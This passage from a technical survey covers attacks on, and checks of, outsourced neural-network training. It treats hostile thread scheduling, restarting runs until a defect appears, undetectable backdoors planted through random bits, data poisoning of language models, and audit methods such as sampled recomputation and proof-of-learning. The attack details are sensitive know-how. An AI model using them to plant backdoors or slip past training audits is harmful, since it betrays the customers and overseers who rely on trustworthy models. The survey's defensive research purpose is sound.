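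This defence is a poor fit for language models. Tolerating 250 planted documents requires the winning answer to lead by about 500 votes, so the developer would have to train at least 500 models, each on a very small part of the data, and find a way to combine their text outputs by vote.

### Rules for outvoting bad workers

Byzantine-robust training comes from settings where a trusted server coordinates workers it cannot supervise. In federated learning, Mo and colleagues explain, the server does not control participants' local training and cannot verify that they followed the agreed procedure. A single faulty update can make the shared model unusable. Because the server can't check an update in isolation, robust rules compare updates with one another.

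Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, selects the gradient closest to its neighbours. With n workers, of which at most f are bad, the server adds up the squared distances from each gradient to the n − f − 2 nearest others and takes a step with the gradient that has the smallest total. For example, seven workers, at most two of them bad, might train a model with one weight. The five honest gradients are 8, 10, 11, 12 and 15, and the two false ones are 60 and 90. The average of all seven is 29.4, far from any honest value. Krum selects 10 because its total over the three nearest neighbours, 9, is the smallest. The total is 11 for the gradient of 11 and 5,229 for the gradient of 60.

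The proof requires

n > 2f + 2

so 64 workers can include at most 30 bad ones. With 31, the right-hand side is already 64. A hostile host is not confined to 30. It can pause all 64 workers, and where the program accepts late gradients, all 64 can then deliver gradients for weights that the model no longer has. None of the workers is faulty in the ordinary sense, because each computes correctly on genuine data.

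Comparing the gradients doesn't reveal that they are all stale. In the earlier one-weight example of staleness, the loss is θ²/2, the learning rate is 0.8 and the model has already moved from 1 to 0.2. If every worker still holds a gradient computed at the old weight, all the gradients lie near 1. Krum measures only how closely gradients agree, so it selects one from the middle of this group, and the weight moves to 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, past the minimum.

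In synchronous training, a host that controls the data order can defeat the rule in a similar way. It could give all 64 workers minibatches dominated by the same label. The workers would compute their gradients correctly, but the gradients would be similar to one another and biased. If the host also runs the program that applies Krum, and that program is not in an enclave, the host can ignore the result.

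Robust rules remain useful when different parties control the machines. If four providers run 16 workers each and the customer runs the server, one hostile provider stays within Krum's limit of 30 workers, but two acting together exceed it. The rules also protect against accidental faults, such as a processor that returns wrong results, if the faults affect only some of the workers.

### Why not change the weights directly?

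One objection to the indirect attacks is that an adversary who controls the operating system could alter the training data or overwrite the model's weights, and so would have little reason to pause threads or search for a harmful order.

The objection is largely right when there is no enclave, since direct editing gives the host more control for less effort than any published indirect attack. A customer who trains on an unprotected machine should worry about direct tampering first.

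Indirect attacks may still appeal to someone with only partial access. A storage administrator can influence the order in which files arrive without being able to read the training program's memory. Someone who runs a cluster's job scheduler may be able to pause jobs but not inspect them. Large organisations divide such duties among many people, so attackers with partial control are probably more common than those with full control.

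A changed order or seed also looks innocent, because it leaves the training files and the program intact and resembles the variation between honest runs. An altered file would fail a hash check, and an altered program would differ from the published version. Editing the weights in memory leaves the files intact too, so a hostile order is harder to detect than an edited weight only if somebody recomputes individual steps. Recomputation would show that the edited weight does not follow from any minibatch, but every step in a hostile order is correct arithmetic on genuine examples.

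The objection fails when the enclave works, because the host can then interfere only indirectly. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues believed their attack was the first to show that a class of programs can lose integrity inside an enclave without having a bug. How much this matters depends on the customer's choices. If the program controls its own shuffling and seed, the host can manipulate mainly the scheduling of asynchronous training. If the attacker can break the enclave, for example with a device attached to the memory, they can tamper with training directly again, and the objection holds.

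### Who the adversary may be

A dishonest cloud operator has the strongest position. It controls the supervisor software, the hardware and most records of what happened, but it could lose its customers if they catch it, so it has reason to prefer methods it can deny. A rogue administrator starts with a legitimate login, though perhaps to only part of the system, and colleagues may keep logs that he cannot erase. An intruder who has taken over the supervisor software has no physical access and risks discovery for as long as he stays. He would need to control the software at the right time, which for the scheduling attacks includes the end of training.

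A case at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, shows that insiders do interfere with training. ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Its internal notice of 5 November 2024 accused him of writing and altering code to attack his team's training jobs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team's resources were allocated, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, 2026).

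Fortune described social media posts that put the damage from the incident at up to $10 million. ByteDance said claims of more than 8,000 affected GPUs and losses above $10 million were seriously exaggerated, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

ByteDance sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to a Reuters report in The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also had to forfeit his wages. He says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus some of the company's legal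 costs.

The extent of the interference remains in dispute. In a podcast released in October 2026, the intern admitted using a program written with GPT's help to stop or hang another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He denied affecting anyone else's research. Former colleagues allege in a document that the interference lasted about four months, affected two projects and included altering code for sampling data and processing gradients. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网 published its report.

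If the colleagues are right, the case supports the claim that sabotage can pass for ordinary trouble. They describe months in which the team could not tell whether its failures came from the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. But the intern admits to disruption, and neither side describes a finished model with a backdoor. He also worked inside the company, so he did not need control of a cloud provider's supervisor software. The colleagues say that a team member found altered PyTorch code on one machine by chance, and that the login records showed that only the intern and the machine's owners had logged in. An attacker who also controlled those records could have deleted the intern's entry.

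## Why training integrity is hard to define

A customer who accuses a host of tampering needs a standard for what an honest run would have produced. Training a neural network rarely has a single right answer, so the standard has to separate acceptable results from results that the host arranged. The trained model depends on four things:

θ = F(D, h, r, s)

Here D is the data, h the code and settings, r the random bits and s the schedule. The customer chooses D and h. In an honest run, chance determines r and the ordinary load on the machine determines s.

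Some attacks clearly violate training integrity because they produce models that no honest r and s could give. One such attack flips bits in the weights. Another repeats some images and omits others within an epoch, which no honest shuffle does.

Training integrity is harder to define when the host only picks r or s. In the earlier example with one weight and two asynchronous workers, the weight ends at 0.04 or −0.6 depending only on when the second worker reads it, and asynchronous SGD allows both schedules. If training integrity required only that the agreed procedure could have produced the model, a host that deliberately arranged the worse schedule would not violate it.

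A stricter definition could require the model to match a reference run exactly, require its distribution to be close to that of honest runs, or limit the harm it does.

### Matching a reference run bit for bit

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes an enclave added to the IPU, Graphcore's AI processor. The paper defines integrity to mean that the trained model is bit-for-bit identical to the one that would have resulted without the attacker.

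This definition suits the IPU because its compiler decides in advance which core does what and when data move between cores. The developer also supplies the starting weights and learning rate in encrypted form. If the other random bits are also fixed, F has only one possible value. Vaswani and colleagues contrast this with GPUs, where software on the host controls execution.

The definition excludes harmless variation as well as every attack that changes the model. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Two honest runs that add their gradients in a different order can therefore produce different models and fail the test. To prevent this, the customer has to give up asynchronous training and fix the order of every calculation.

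On the IPU, the protection itself added little time to longer runs. Training ResNet-110, an image-recognition network, for 64 epochs took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without it. Training the much smaller ResNet-20 took 58% longer with protection, and almost all of the extra time went to setting up the encryption hardware with unfinished firmware.

A customer can check directly that a training run met the definition only by repeating the whole run. Otherwise she has to rely on attestation or on a proof of correct execution. Vaswani and colleagues confirmed that protected and unprotected training gave the same accuracy, but they did not report a bitwise comparison. Equal accuracy is much weaker evidence than a bitwise match, because two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of images.

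### Staying close to the distribution of honest runs

A more tolerant definition compares probabilities. Let P be the distribution of models from honest runs and Q the distribution when the host interferes. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest amount by which the probability of any model property differs between them. If this distance is at most 0.01, a defect that appears in 2% of honest runs can appear in at most 3% of runs with interference.

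This definition allows asynchronous training and harmless rounding differences. It excludes the published scheduling, ordering and dropout attacks that have large effects, because honest runs almost never produce such biased models. But somebody has to specify P, which is hard because honest schedules vary with the machine and its load, so a busy data centre may have a different distribution from a quiet one.

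The customer also can't check it from the model she receives, because that model is a single draw from Q. Even if she trains hundreds of models herself to estimate P, she learns nothing about how often the host would have delivered a bad model.

### Limiting the harm

The customer could instead ignore how the host produced the model and set a limit on a measure of harm. For example, she might require at least 90% accuracy on her test images and reject any model that gives one label to more than 12% of a balanced set. Such limits place no restrictions on training, and checking them takes little computation. The convergence bounds for delayed updates give the same kind of guarantee, using training loss as the measure.

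A definition of training integrity that sets limits on measured harms rules out only the harms someone thought to measure, and which harms matter depends on how people later use the model. A gap in error rates between men and women matters in a lending model but has no meaning for a model that sorts photographs of clothing. If another company later builds the model into a different product, the original limit may apply to the wrong harm.

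The table applies the three definitions to attacks from earlier sections and to two that the rest of this section examines.

| Attack | Bit-for-bit match | Close distribution | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling threads to favour a label | Excluded | Excluded if the effect is large | Excluded if the customer measures label bias |
| Planting a backdoor by replacing minibatches | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded only if the measure covers the trigger |
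| Restarting until a run has a chosen defect | Excluded if the seed and schedule are fixed in advance | Excluded | Excluded only if the defect exceeds the limit |
| Hiding a backdoor in the random bits | Excluded if the host cannot choose the bits | Sometimes allowed | Excluded only if the measure covers the trigger |

### An adversary that reacts to the run

The notation F(D, h, r, s) treats the schedule as a fixed input, but a host can choose each pause after watching the run so far. If ℓ(t) is the information that leaks to the host at step t, the schedule is really

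s(t) = A(ℓ(1), …, ℓ(t))

where A is the host's strategy. The same power to pause threads does more damage when more information leaks. A host that pauses a thread blindly will usually hold an ordinary minibatch, whereas one that can count page accesses can wait for a lopsided one.

A guarantee therefore has to specify what leaks. Vaswani and colleagues do this for the IPU. The host can observe the size and number of minibatches but not their contents, and can measure power consumption and the time each step takes.

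Even a complete list would not give a limit on the damage to a neural network. Mo and colleagues note that there is still no accurate description of how training progresses in such networks. The strongest proofs about hostile delays assume convex losses, which neural networks lack.

### Restarting until the result suits the host

Vaswani and colleagues exclude progress from their definition of integrity, and the host can end a job on the IPU at any time. Mo and colleagues observe that attacks on the availability of machine learning have drawn little attention, probably because they resemble availability attacks on other systems. But by stopping a training run, the host can also change which model the customer gets.

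Suppose an unwanted property appears by chance in a fraction p of honest runs, and each restart draws new random bits. The host discards every run without the property and delivers the first one that has it. The probability that it needs exactly k runs is

(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p

This distribution has mean 1/p, so a property with p = 0.01 takes 100 runs on average. The chance of finding it within K runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is 63% for 100 runs and reaches 95% at 299. Although every run is honest from start to finish, the total variation distance between the distributions of delivered and honest models is at least 1 − p, or 0.99, because the probability of the property rises from 0.01 to 1.

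The host may not have to repeat whole runs. If the property depends mainly on the last epoch, as the fairness gap largely did in the experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, the host can restore the checkpoint from just before that epoch and replay only that epoch. For a run of 350 epochs, where each replay has the same chance p of success, the computation required is as follows.

| Share of honest runs with the property | Average number of full runs | Full runs for a 95% chance | Average total cost when replaying only the last epoch |
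|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 1.03 runs |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 1.28 runs |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 3.85 runs |

Repeating the whole training run is affordable for small models. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues put the training time of their CIFAR-10 baseline at two hours on a GPU, so 100 runs would take about 200 GPU-hours. Cost is a serious obstacle for large models, since repeating a $10 million run 100 times would cost $1 billion, and a provider could hardly hide that much computing. Fine-tuning is cheaper, and a host that can replay just the end of a large run avoids most of the cost.

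The adversary also has to know which training runs produced a model with the property. On an unprotected machine, the adversary can test each model. If an enclave encrypts the finished model, the adversary has to guess from leaked information, such as which images were in the last minibatches.

A committed seed keeps r the same after every restart, and a fixed schedule keeps s the same. F then gives the same model every time, so the chance of the property stays at p however often the host restarts training. A committed seed alone is not enough for asynchronous training, because each restart would still bring a new schedule.

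Rollback protection stops the host from returning the enclave to an earlier state. Without it, the host could go back to before the seed was fixed and get a different seed, or resume from an old checkpoint with new random bits. In the IPU design, a counter increases each time a job resumes, and the data and model owners have to agree before it can resume, so they could notice repeated restarts. But the design does not guarantee that a job resumes from its latest checkpoint, and the prototype did not yet include secure resumption.

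If the schedule can't be fixed, the customer can limit the number of attempts. When every attempt starts from scratch, allowing K attempts raises the probability of any property from p to at most Kp. With four attempts, a defect that normally appears in 1% of runs appears in at most 4%.

### Backdoors hidden in the random bits

A host that can choose the random bits directly can get the result it wants without relying on chance. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible test will find. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The trainer keeps a secret key and sells applicants small changes to their applications, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that turn a refusal into an approval.

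The paper defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains the model and returns a key, and the second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. The paper gives two main types of construction.

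| | Digital signatures | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for a second version, finding a hidden pattern in random data is hard |
| Hidden from someone who can only query the model | Yes | Yes |
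| Hidden from someone who can read all the weights | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| What the trainer changes | The network itself | Only the random bits |

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the signature construction, the trainer builds a signature checker into the network. The network reads part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and changes its answer when the signature is valid. Someone who reads the weights may notice the checker but can't produce an input that triggers it. Further training may not remove the checker either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

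The random-feature construction is closer to the situation of a restricted host, because the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. The main version concerns networks of the form

output = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

The program draws the weights gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and does not change them, so training sets only the wᵢ. The malicious trainer draws each gᵢ so that its product with a secret key k is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore of the answer. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 3.1, the cosine is about 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 2.5, adding k raises the sum to 5.6, and the cosine becomes about −0.81.

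To anyone without the key, the gᵢ look like ordinary normally distributed numbers. Efficiently telling the gᵢ from such numbers would solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A recent quantum attack does not appear to weaken the assumption that this lattice problem is hard. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the attack applies to lattices with special algebraic structure, and other results from the same work strengthen the case for unstructured ones.

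A proof that the host ran the algorithm correctly would not detect this backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random bits. Committing to a seed blocks the backdoor, because the gᵢ must then be the output of an agreed generator.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Training adjusts all the weights in most networks, and the 2022 paper did not settle whether the backdoor could survive that. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that it also did not settle whether undetectable backdoors are possible in general models whose weights the tester can read. Both 2026 papers extend the idea to modern image classifiers. But planting a backdoor in an already trained classifier requires altering its weights, which a working enclave prevents.

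### A backdoor that the distribution test allows

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks by changing only how the program generates the first layer's random weights. That layer must stay fixed and compress its input into fewer numbers. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values.

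Here the key lets the trainer change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are that close. This might do little harm in a clothing classifier, but it would be serious in a system that treats similar outputs as evidence that two photographs show the same person.

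The total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is about √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. When m is small enough compared with n, the backdoor satisfies the distribution definition, and even unlimited computing power would not reliably expose it. Honest networks also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody knows where they are. The harm comes from what the trainer knows, which a comparison of models alone leaves out. A better definition would compare the model together with the host's knowledge after honest and backdoored training.

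The guarantee is weak at ordinary sizes. The experiment on Fashion-MNIST used n = 784 and m = 256, for which √(m/n) is 0.57. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a distance of 0.01 would require n to be 10,000 times m. Bogdanov and colleagues leave precise estimates for real networks to future work. They also report that, in the 2022 random-feature construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more effectively than the backdoor does.

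### What testing the finished model can show

Tests of accuracy and label bias can expose cruder attacks, but a clean result does not rule out a backdoor of this kind. Planting one does not require special tools. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the 2022 random-feature construction with standard numerical software. Their statistical tests of the weights and the model's behaviour found no evidence of a difference from clean models. Passing these tests is a much weaker result than the theorem, which covers every efficient test, and they did not attempt to reproduce the hardness proof behind it.

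An outsider who can only poison data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a trigger rule cannot stay hidden in this way if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstruction rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which may be difficult to obtain. The result does not apply to backdoors planted through the random bits or the weights, which a host may control.

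### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to disable a backdoor that she can't detect. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. But a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless.

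Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead propose removing the effect of planted errors without finding them, which they compare to washing germs off one's hands. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 16 and the customer wants 3 + 5. She draws a random number, say 9, and asks the program for 3 + 9, which is 12, and for 5 − 9, which is also 12. She then asks for 12 + 12, which is 8, the right answer. The questions are random, so an error planted at 3 + 5 has almost no effect. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), and repeating the process with many random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

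The paper proves similar results for cases where the true labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. The customer doesn't need to see the weights, and the model may be malicious as long as it is accurate on average. But the method depends on knowing something about the true labels, and the paper shows that no method can work for every data distribution. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or text have the necessary structure. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

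A parallel study by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues treats removal as a game and finds that the defender can win only in some cases. In that game, the attacker chooses the data distribution, and the input to classify is drawn at random. The 2024 paper reverses these roles, which fits the loan example better because a trainer who sells altered applications chooses the inputs.

### The call for formal study and the answers so far

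Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ended their 2020 paper by calling for formal study of the damage a supervisor-level adversary can do during training, so that others could develop provable defences. Later work has partly done this, most clearly for random bits. Work from 2022 and 2026 proves that controlling these bits alone can be enough to plant a backdoor, at least in certain networks. Newer convergence theorems for schedules allow delays that depend on the data, but they bound how much a host can slow training, not which labels a neural network will favour. The evidence that manipulating data order harms neural networks remains mostly experimental.

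Vaswani and colleagues avoid much of the problem by removing the host's control over the schedule. Theirs is the most complete practical solution, but it depends on a processor designed for fixed schedules and only partly solves the problem of restarts. Nobody appears to have published a threat model in which one host can set the schedule, watch memory accesses and restart runs, along with a proven limit on what that host can do to a neural network.

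## Checking that training was carried out as agreed

Without a proven limit on the damage a hostile host can do, a customer needs evidence about the run that produced her model. She can have some of its steps recomputed, pay a second provider to train the same model, examine a log of the run, or demand a cryptographic proof. Each method compares the run with the procedure the parties agreed on, so it can expose only departures from that procedure.

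### Recomputing a sample of the steps

Repeating every step to check the training takes as much computation as the training itself. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) trains on an untrusted GPU and uses an SGX enclave on the same machine to check part of the GPU's work. It assumes that the attacker controls the GPU and all the host's software but cannot get into the enclave.

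The enclave draws each minibatch and supplies all the random numbers. The GPU returns a gradient, which the enclave uses to update the weights. For steps chosen at random, the enclave restores the earlier weights, recomputes the gradient and compares it with the GPU's. These checks can be queued while the GPU continues training, and the enclave signs the final model only if it finds no discrepancy. The GPU processes the data unencrypted, so the method suits public data such as photographs of traffic signs.

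Most of the recomputation is matrix multiplication, and a method that Freivalds published in 1977 can check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose the GPU multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports a product with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50. The enclave picks a random vector, say (1, 1). Multiplying the second matrix by it gives (11, 15), and multiplying the first matrix by that result gives (41, 93). Multiplying the reported product by the same random vector gives (41, 94), which doesn't match, so the reported product is wrong. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. The method made the enclave about 2.2 times faster on VGG networks but only 1.2 times faster on ResNets.

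If m steps are false and the enclave checks each step with probability q, the probability that it catches at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^m

For a given checking rate, the length of the run does not affect the chance of missing false steps. The CIFAR-10 run that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked has about 273,000 steps with minibatches of 64, and their main attack at that minibatch size needed two harmful updates. If both counted as false steps, a 1% check would recompute about 2,730 steps and miss both with probability 0.99², or 98%.

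| False steps | Caught by a 1% check | Caught by a 10% check | Share to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 19% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% | 1.2% |

Sampling therefore works well against an attacker who has to interfere often. If a host spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 training steps, checking 1% of the steps would probably catch it, but probably not if the host put them all in two or three steps.

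Asvadishirehjini and colleagues have the enclave limit every gradient value to a narrow range (clipping), which forces the attacker to interfere often. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the limit was 0.0005 and the initial learning rate was 0.1, so one false step could move a weight by at most 0.00005, ignoring momentum. Their simulated attacker added images with a trigger to the minibatches until the backdoor worked, then stopped, and resumed if the backdoor faded. Attacks at randomly scattered steps failed. In separate CIFAR-10 runs without an attack, clipping hardly affected accuracy when the learning rate was suitable.

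By one estimate, checking about 10% of training steps catches an attacker who falsifies five in every 100,000 more than 99.9% of the time. That estimate is consistent with a run of about 1.4 million steps, of which 70 would be false. If only five steps were false in the whole run, a 10% check would miss all of them 59% of the time.

The method was 2 to 20 times faster than training entirely inside the enclave, which is much slower than ordinary GPU training. The largest networks in the timing tests were VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and the backdoor tests used three small image collections.

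### Why a stale update can pass

An auditor may find no incorrect step in training that ran under a hostile schedule. In the earlier example with one weight, the second worker's gradient of 1 is stale when it arrives because the worker computed it from an old weight, but an auditor who recomputes it from that recorded weight also gets 1. The subtraction that takes the weight from 0.2 to −0.6 is also correct, so the update passes the audit.

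The auditor must therefore check the schedule too. The log has to record which version of the weights the program used to compute each gradient, which version it applied the gradient to, and the learning rate. The agreement has to define which combinations are acceptable. A rule that the learning rate must match the current epoch would expose the stale-learning-rate attack. A limit on staleness gives only partial protection against the stale-gradient attack.

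The safest agreement fixes the schedule completely, so each step must start from the weights the previous step produced. *Training Witnesses* describes a log that enforces this by comparing the state recorded after each update with the state recorded before the next. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a skipped or reordered update makes the cryptographic proof fail.

### Why honest GPUs disagree

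A mismatch between two machines' results is evidence of tampering only if honest machines always get the same result, and normally they do not. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same network on three NVIDIA GPU models with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same GPU model gave the same results, but the three GPU models produced different networks.

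The main cause is that floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. GPUs with different numbers of cores split a long sum differently, and differences in memory speed change which part finishes first. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe two more, besides the different random number generators on different platforms:

- Some processors compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With two significant digits, 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 is 0.01 if the processor rounds once. If it first rounds 1.21 to 1.2, the answer is 0.
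- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, but NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.

Srivastava and colleagues control the differences by computing in 64 bits and rounding each layer's results to 32 bits. This usually removes small discrepancies, but not when two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if the machines round to one decimal place, 0.2499 on the trainer's GPU becomes 0.2, while 0.2501 on the auditor's becomes 0.3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

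The auditor must not copy every rounding decision the trainer made. Suppose they round to one decimal place, and the trainer computes 0.1999 while the auditor computes 0.2001. Both should get 0.2, but the trainer gets there by rounding up, and an auditor who also rounded up would get 0.3. The trainer therefore records a rounding direction only for results close to a midpoint such as 0.25, where a small difference between GPUs could change the rounded value. The method relies on a limit on how far two GPUs' results can differ, which Srivastava and colleagues established by experiment.

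With these logs, the three GPUs produced identical weights throughout full training of ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning of GPT-2 (117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The logs for ResNet-50 used about 96 megabytes per step, or roughly 7.5 terabytes over 100 epochs, although the auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded decisions at each step.

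The logs also give a dishonest trainer a little freedom. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the results that lie near a rounding boundary, try different rounding directions, and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues consider this too limited to plant a chosen backdoor, because the data and settings must still be correct. But the trainer can still produce several different models from one committed seed, much as an adversary who controls the host can restart training until it yields a model they want. Rounding more coarsely reduces this freedom. At 27 bits, the auditor needed no corrections on either task, but training was slower.

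The other remedy is to fix the order of operations. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library called RepOps. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps can compute different entries in parallel while adding the terms of each entry in a fixed order. It needs no rounding logs and leaves the trainer no choice of rounding direction.

### Settling a dispute at the first differing step

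Once honest machines produce exactly the same results, a judge with little computing power can settle a dispute about a long training run. Srivastava and colleagues adapt a procedure for this from work on blockchains. A suspicious client asks an auditor to repeat the training. The trainer and the auditor each hash the weights at every checkpoint, then hash the hashes in pairs until one remains. If their final hashes match, the two runs match.

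If the hashes differ, the parties compare the two hashes one level down, follow the branch that contains the earliest difference, and repeat until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With a checkpoint at each of 273,000 steps, this takes 19 comparisons. The judge repeats only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to find out who is wrong, so an auditor can't win by making a false accusation. A trainer who refuses to supply a hash fails the audit.

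The client needs only one honest auditor among several to expose any change to the weights. But each auditor has to repeat the whole run, and the trainer has to share the data and any private starting model with them.

Arun and colleagues apply the same idea when a client gives one job to two or more providers from the start. If the results differ, a referee finds the disputed step from checkpoint hashes. Each provider saves N checkpoints, reruns the first interval in which they disagree, and saves N more within it. The repeated share of the run is at most

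1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

which is about 5% for 20 checkpoints and 1% for 100. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take up several terabytes.

The referee then finds the first operation within that step where the providers disagree. Both supply hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. If one provider ran the wrong operation, the referee can tell from the agreed model. If they disagree about an input, each has to prove where its value came from. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model.

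Arun and colleagues timed RepOps on models up to Llama-8B, which took 126% longer than usual to fine-tune. The second provider roughly doubles the total computation. The total is still far less than a cryptographic proof requires, but the 2025 version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers.

The guarantee requires at least one honest provider, because no dispute arises if all of them deliver the same false model. Arun and colleagues warn that providers may share a data centre. A customer worried about the supervisor software should therefore choose providers that run on different operators' machines.

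### Training logs as evidence

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets a verifier check training without repeating the whole run. The trainer saves frequent checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. In honest training, each step usually changes the weights only slightly, so the verifier recomputes the intervals with the largest changes. Results can differ between GPUs even without tampering, so the verifier accepts any result that is close enough to the saved checkpoint.

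That tolerance gives a dishonest trainer room to cheat. If the verifier accepts an error of 0.001 in a weight after each interval, a trainer could move that weight by up to 1 over 1,000 intervals. A trainer could also use undeclared data and then search for declared examples with nearly the same gradient, as Shumailov and colleagues did to imitate poisoned minibatches. If the verifier always checks the largest changes, the trainer can keep its false changes small to avoid the check. Srivastava and colleagues cite Thudi and others (2022), Fang and others (2023) and Kong and others (2023), who forged such logs or showed that the checks fail. Storage is another obstacle, because saving GPT-2's weights takes 2.78 gigabytes per step.

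The 2023 method by Choi and colleagues tests whether each checkpoint fits its place in the log. A model tends to do unusually well on examples it has just trained on, so the verifier checks that each checkpoint shows this effect for the data listed just before it. The method resists several attacks on proof-of-learning, but it works only for supervised learning and assumes that the effect always occurs. In tests reported in *Training Witnesses*, it could not reliably detect added data, because a model can show the effect for every listed example and still have trained on others.

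*Training Witnesses* describes a program that logs a fingerprint of the weights at every training step and occasionally recomputes a step. To make the fingerprint, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result, which is much faster than hashing or saving all the weights. Changing even a few weights would almost certainly change the fingerprint. After recording a step's result, the program uses a hash of the record to decide whether to recompute that step, so the trainer cannot know in advance which steps are safe to falsify.

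Training a 2.02-billion-parameter model with 1% of steps recomputed took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. An attacker who knew the random directions still could not substantially change a 100-million-parameter model's answers without detection. In data-tampering tests, the log almost always exposed substitutions large enough for known poisoning attacks, but the false data in those tests were spread evenly over the run. The 1% check would usually miss an attack confined to two steps.

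The design assumes an attacker with only user-level control of the machine, and it relies on an obfuscated recording program that the attacker cannot alter. A supervisor-level attacker could change that program's memory on an ordinary machine, so the program would have to run in an enclave.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

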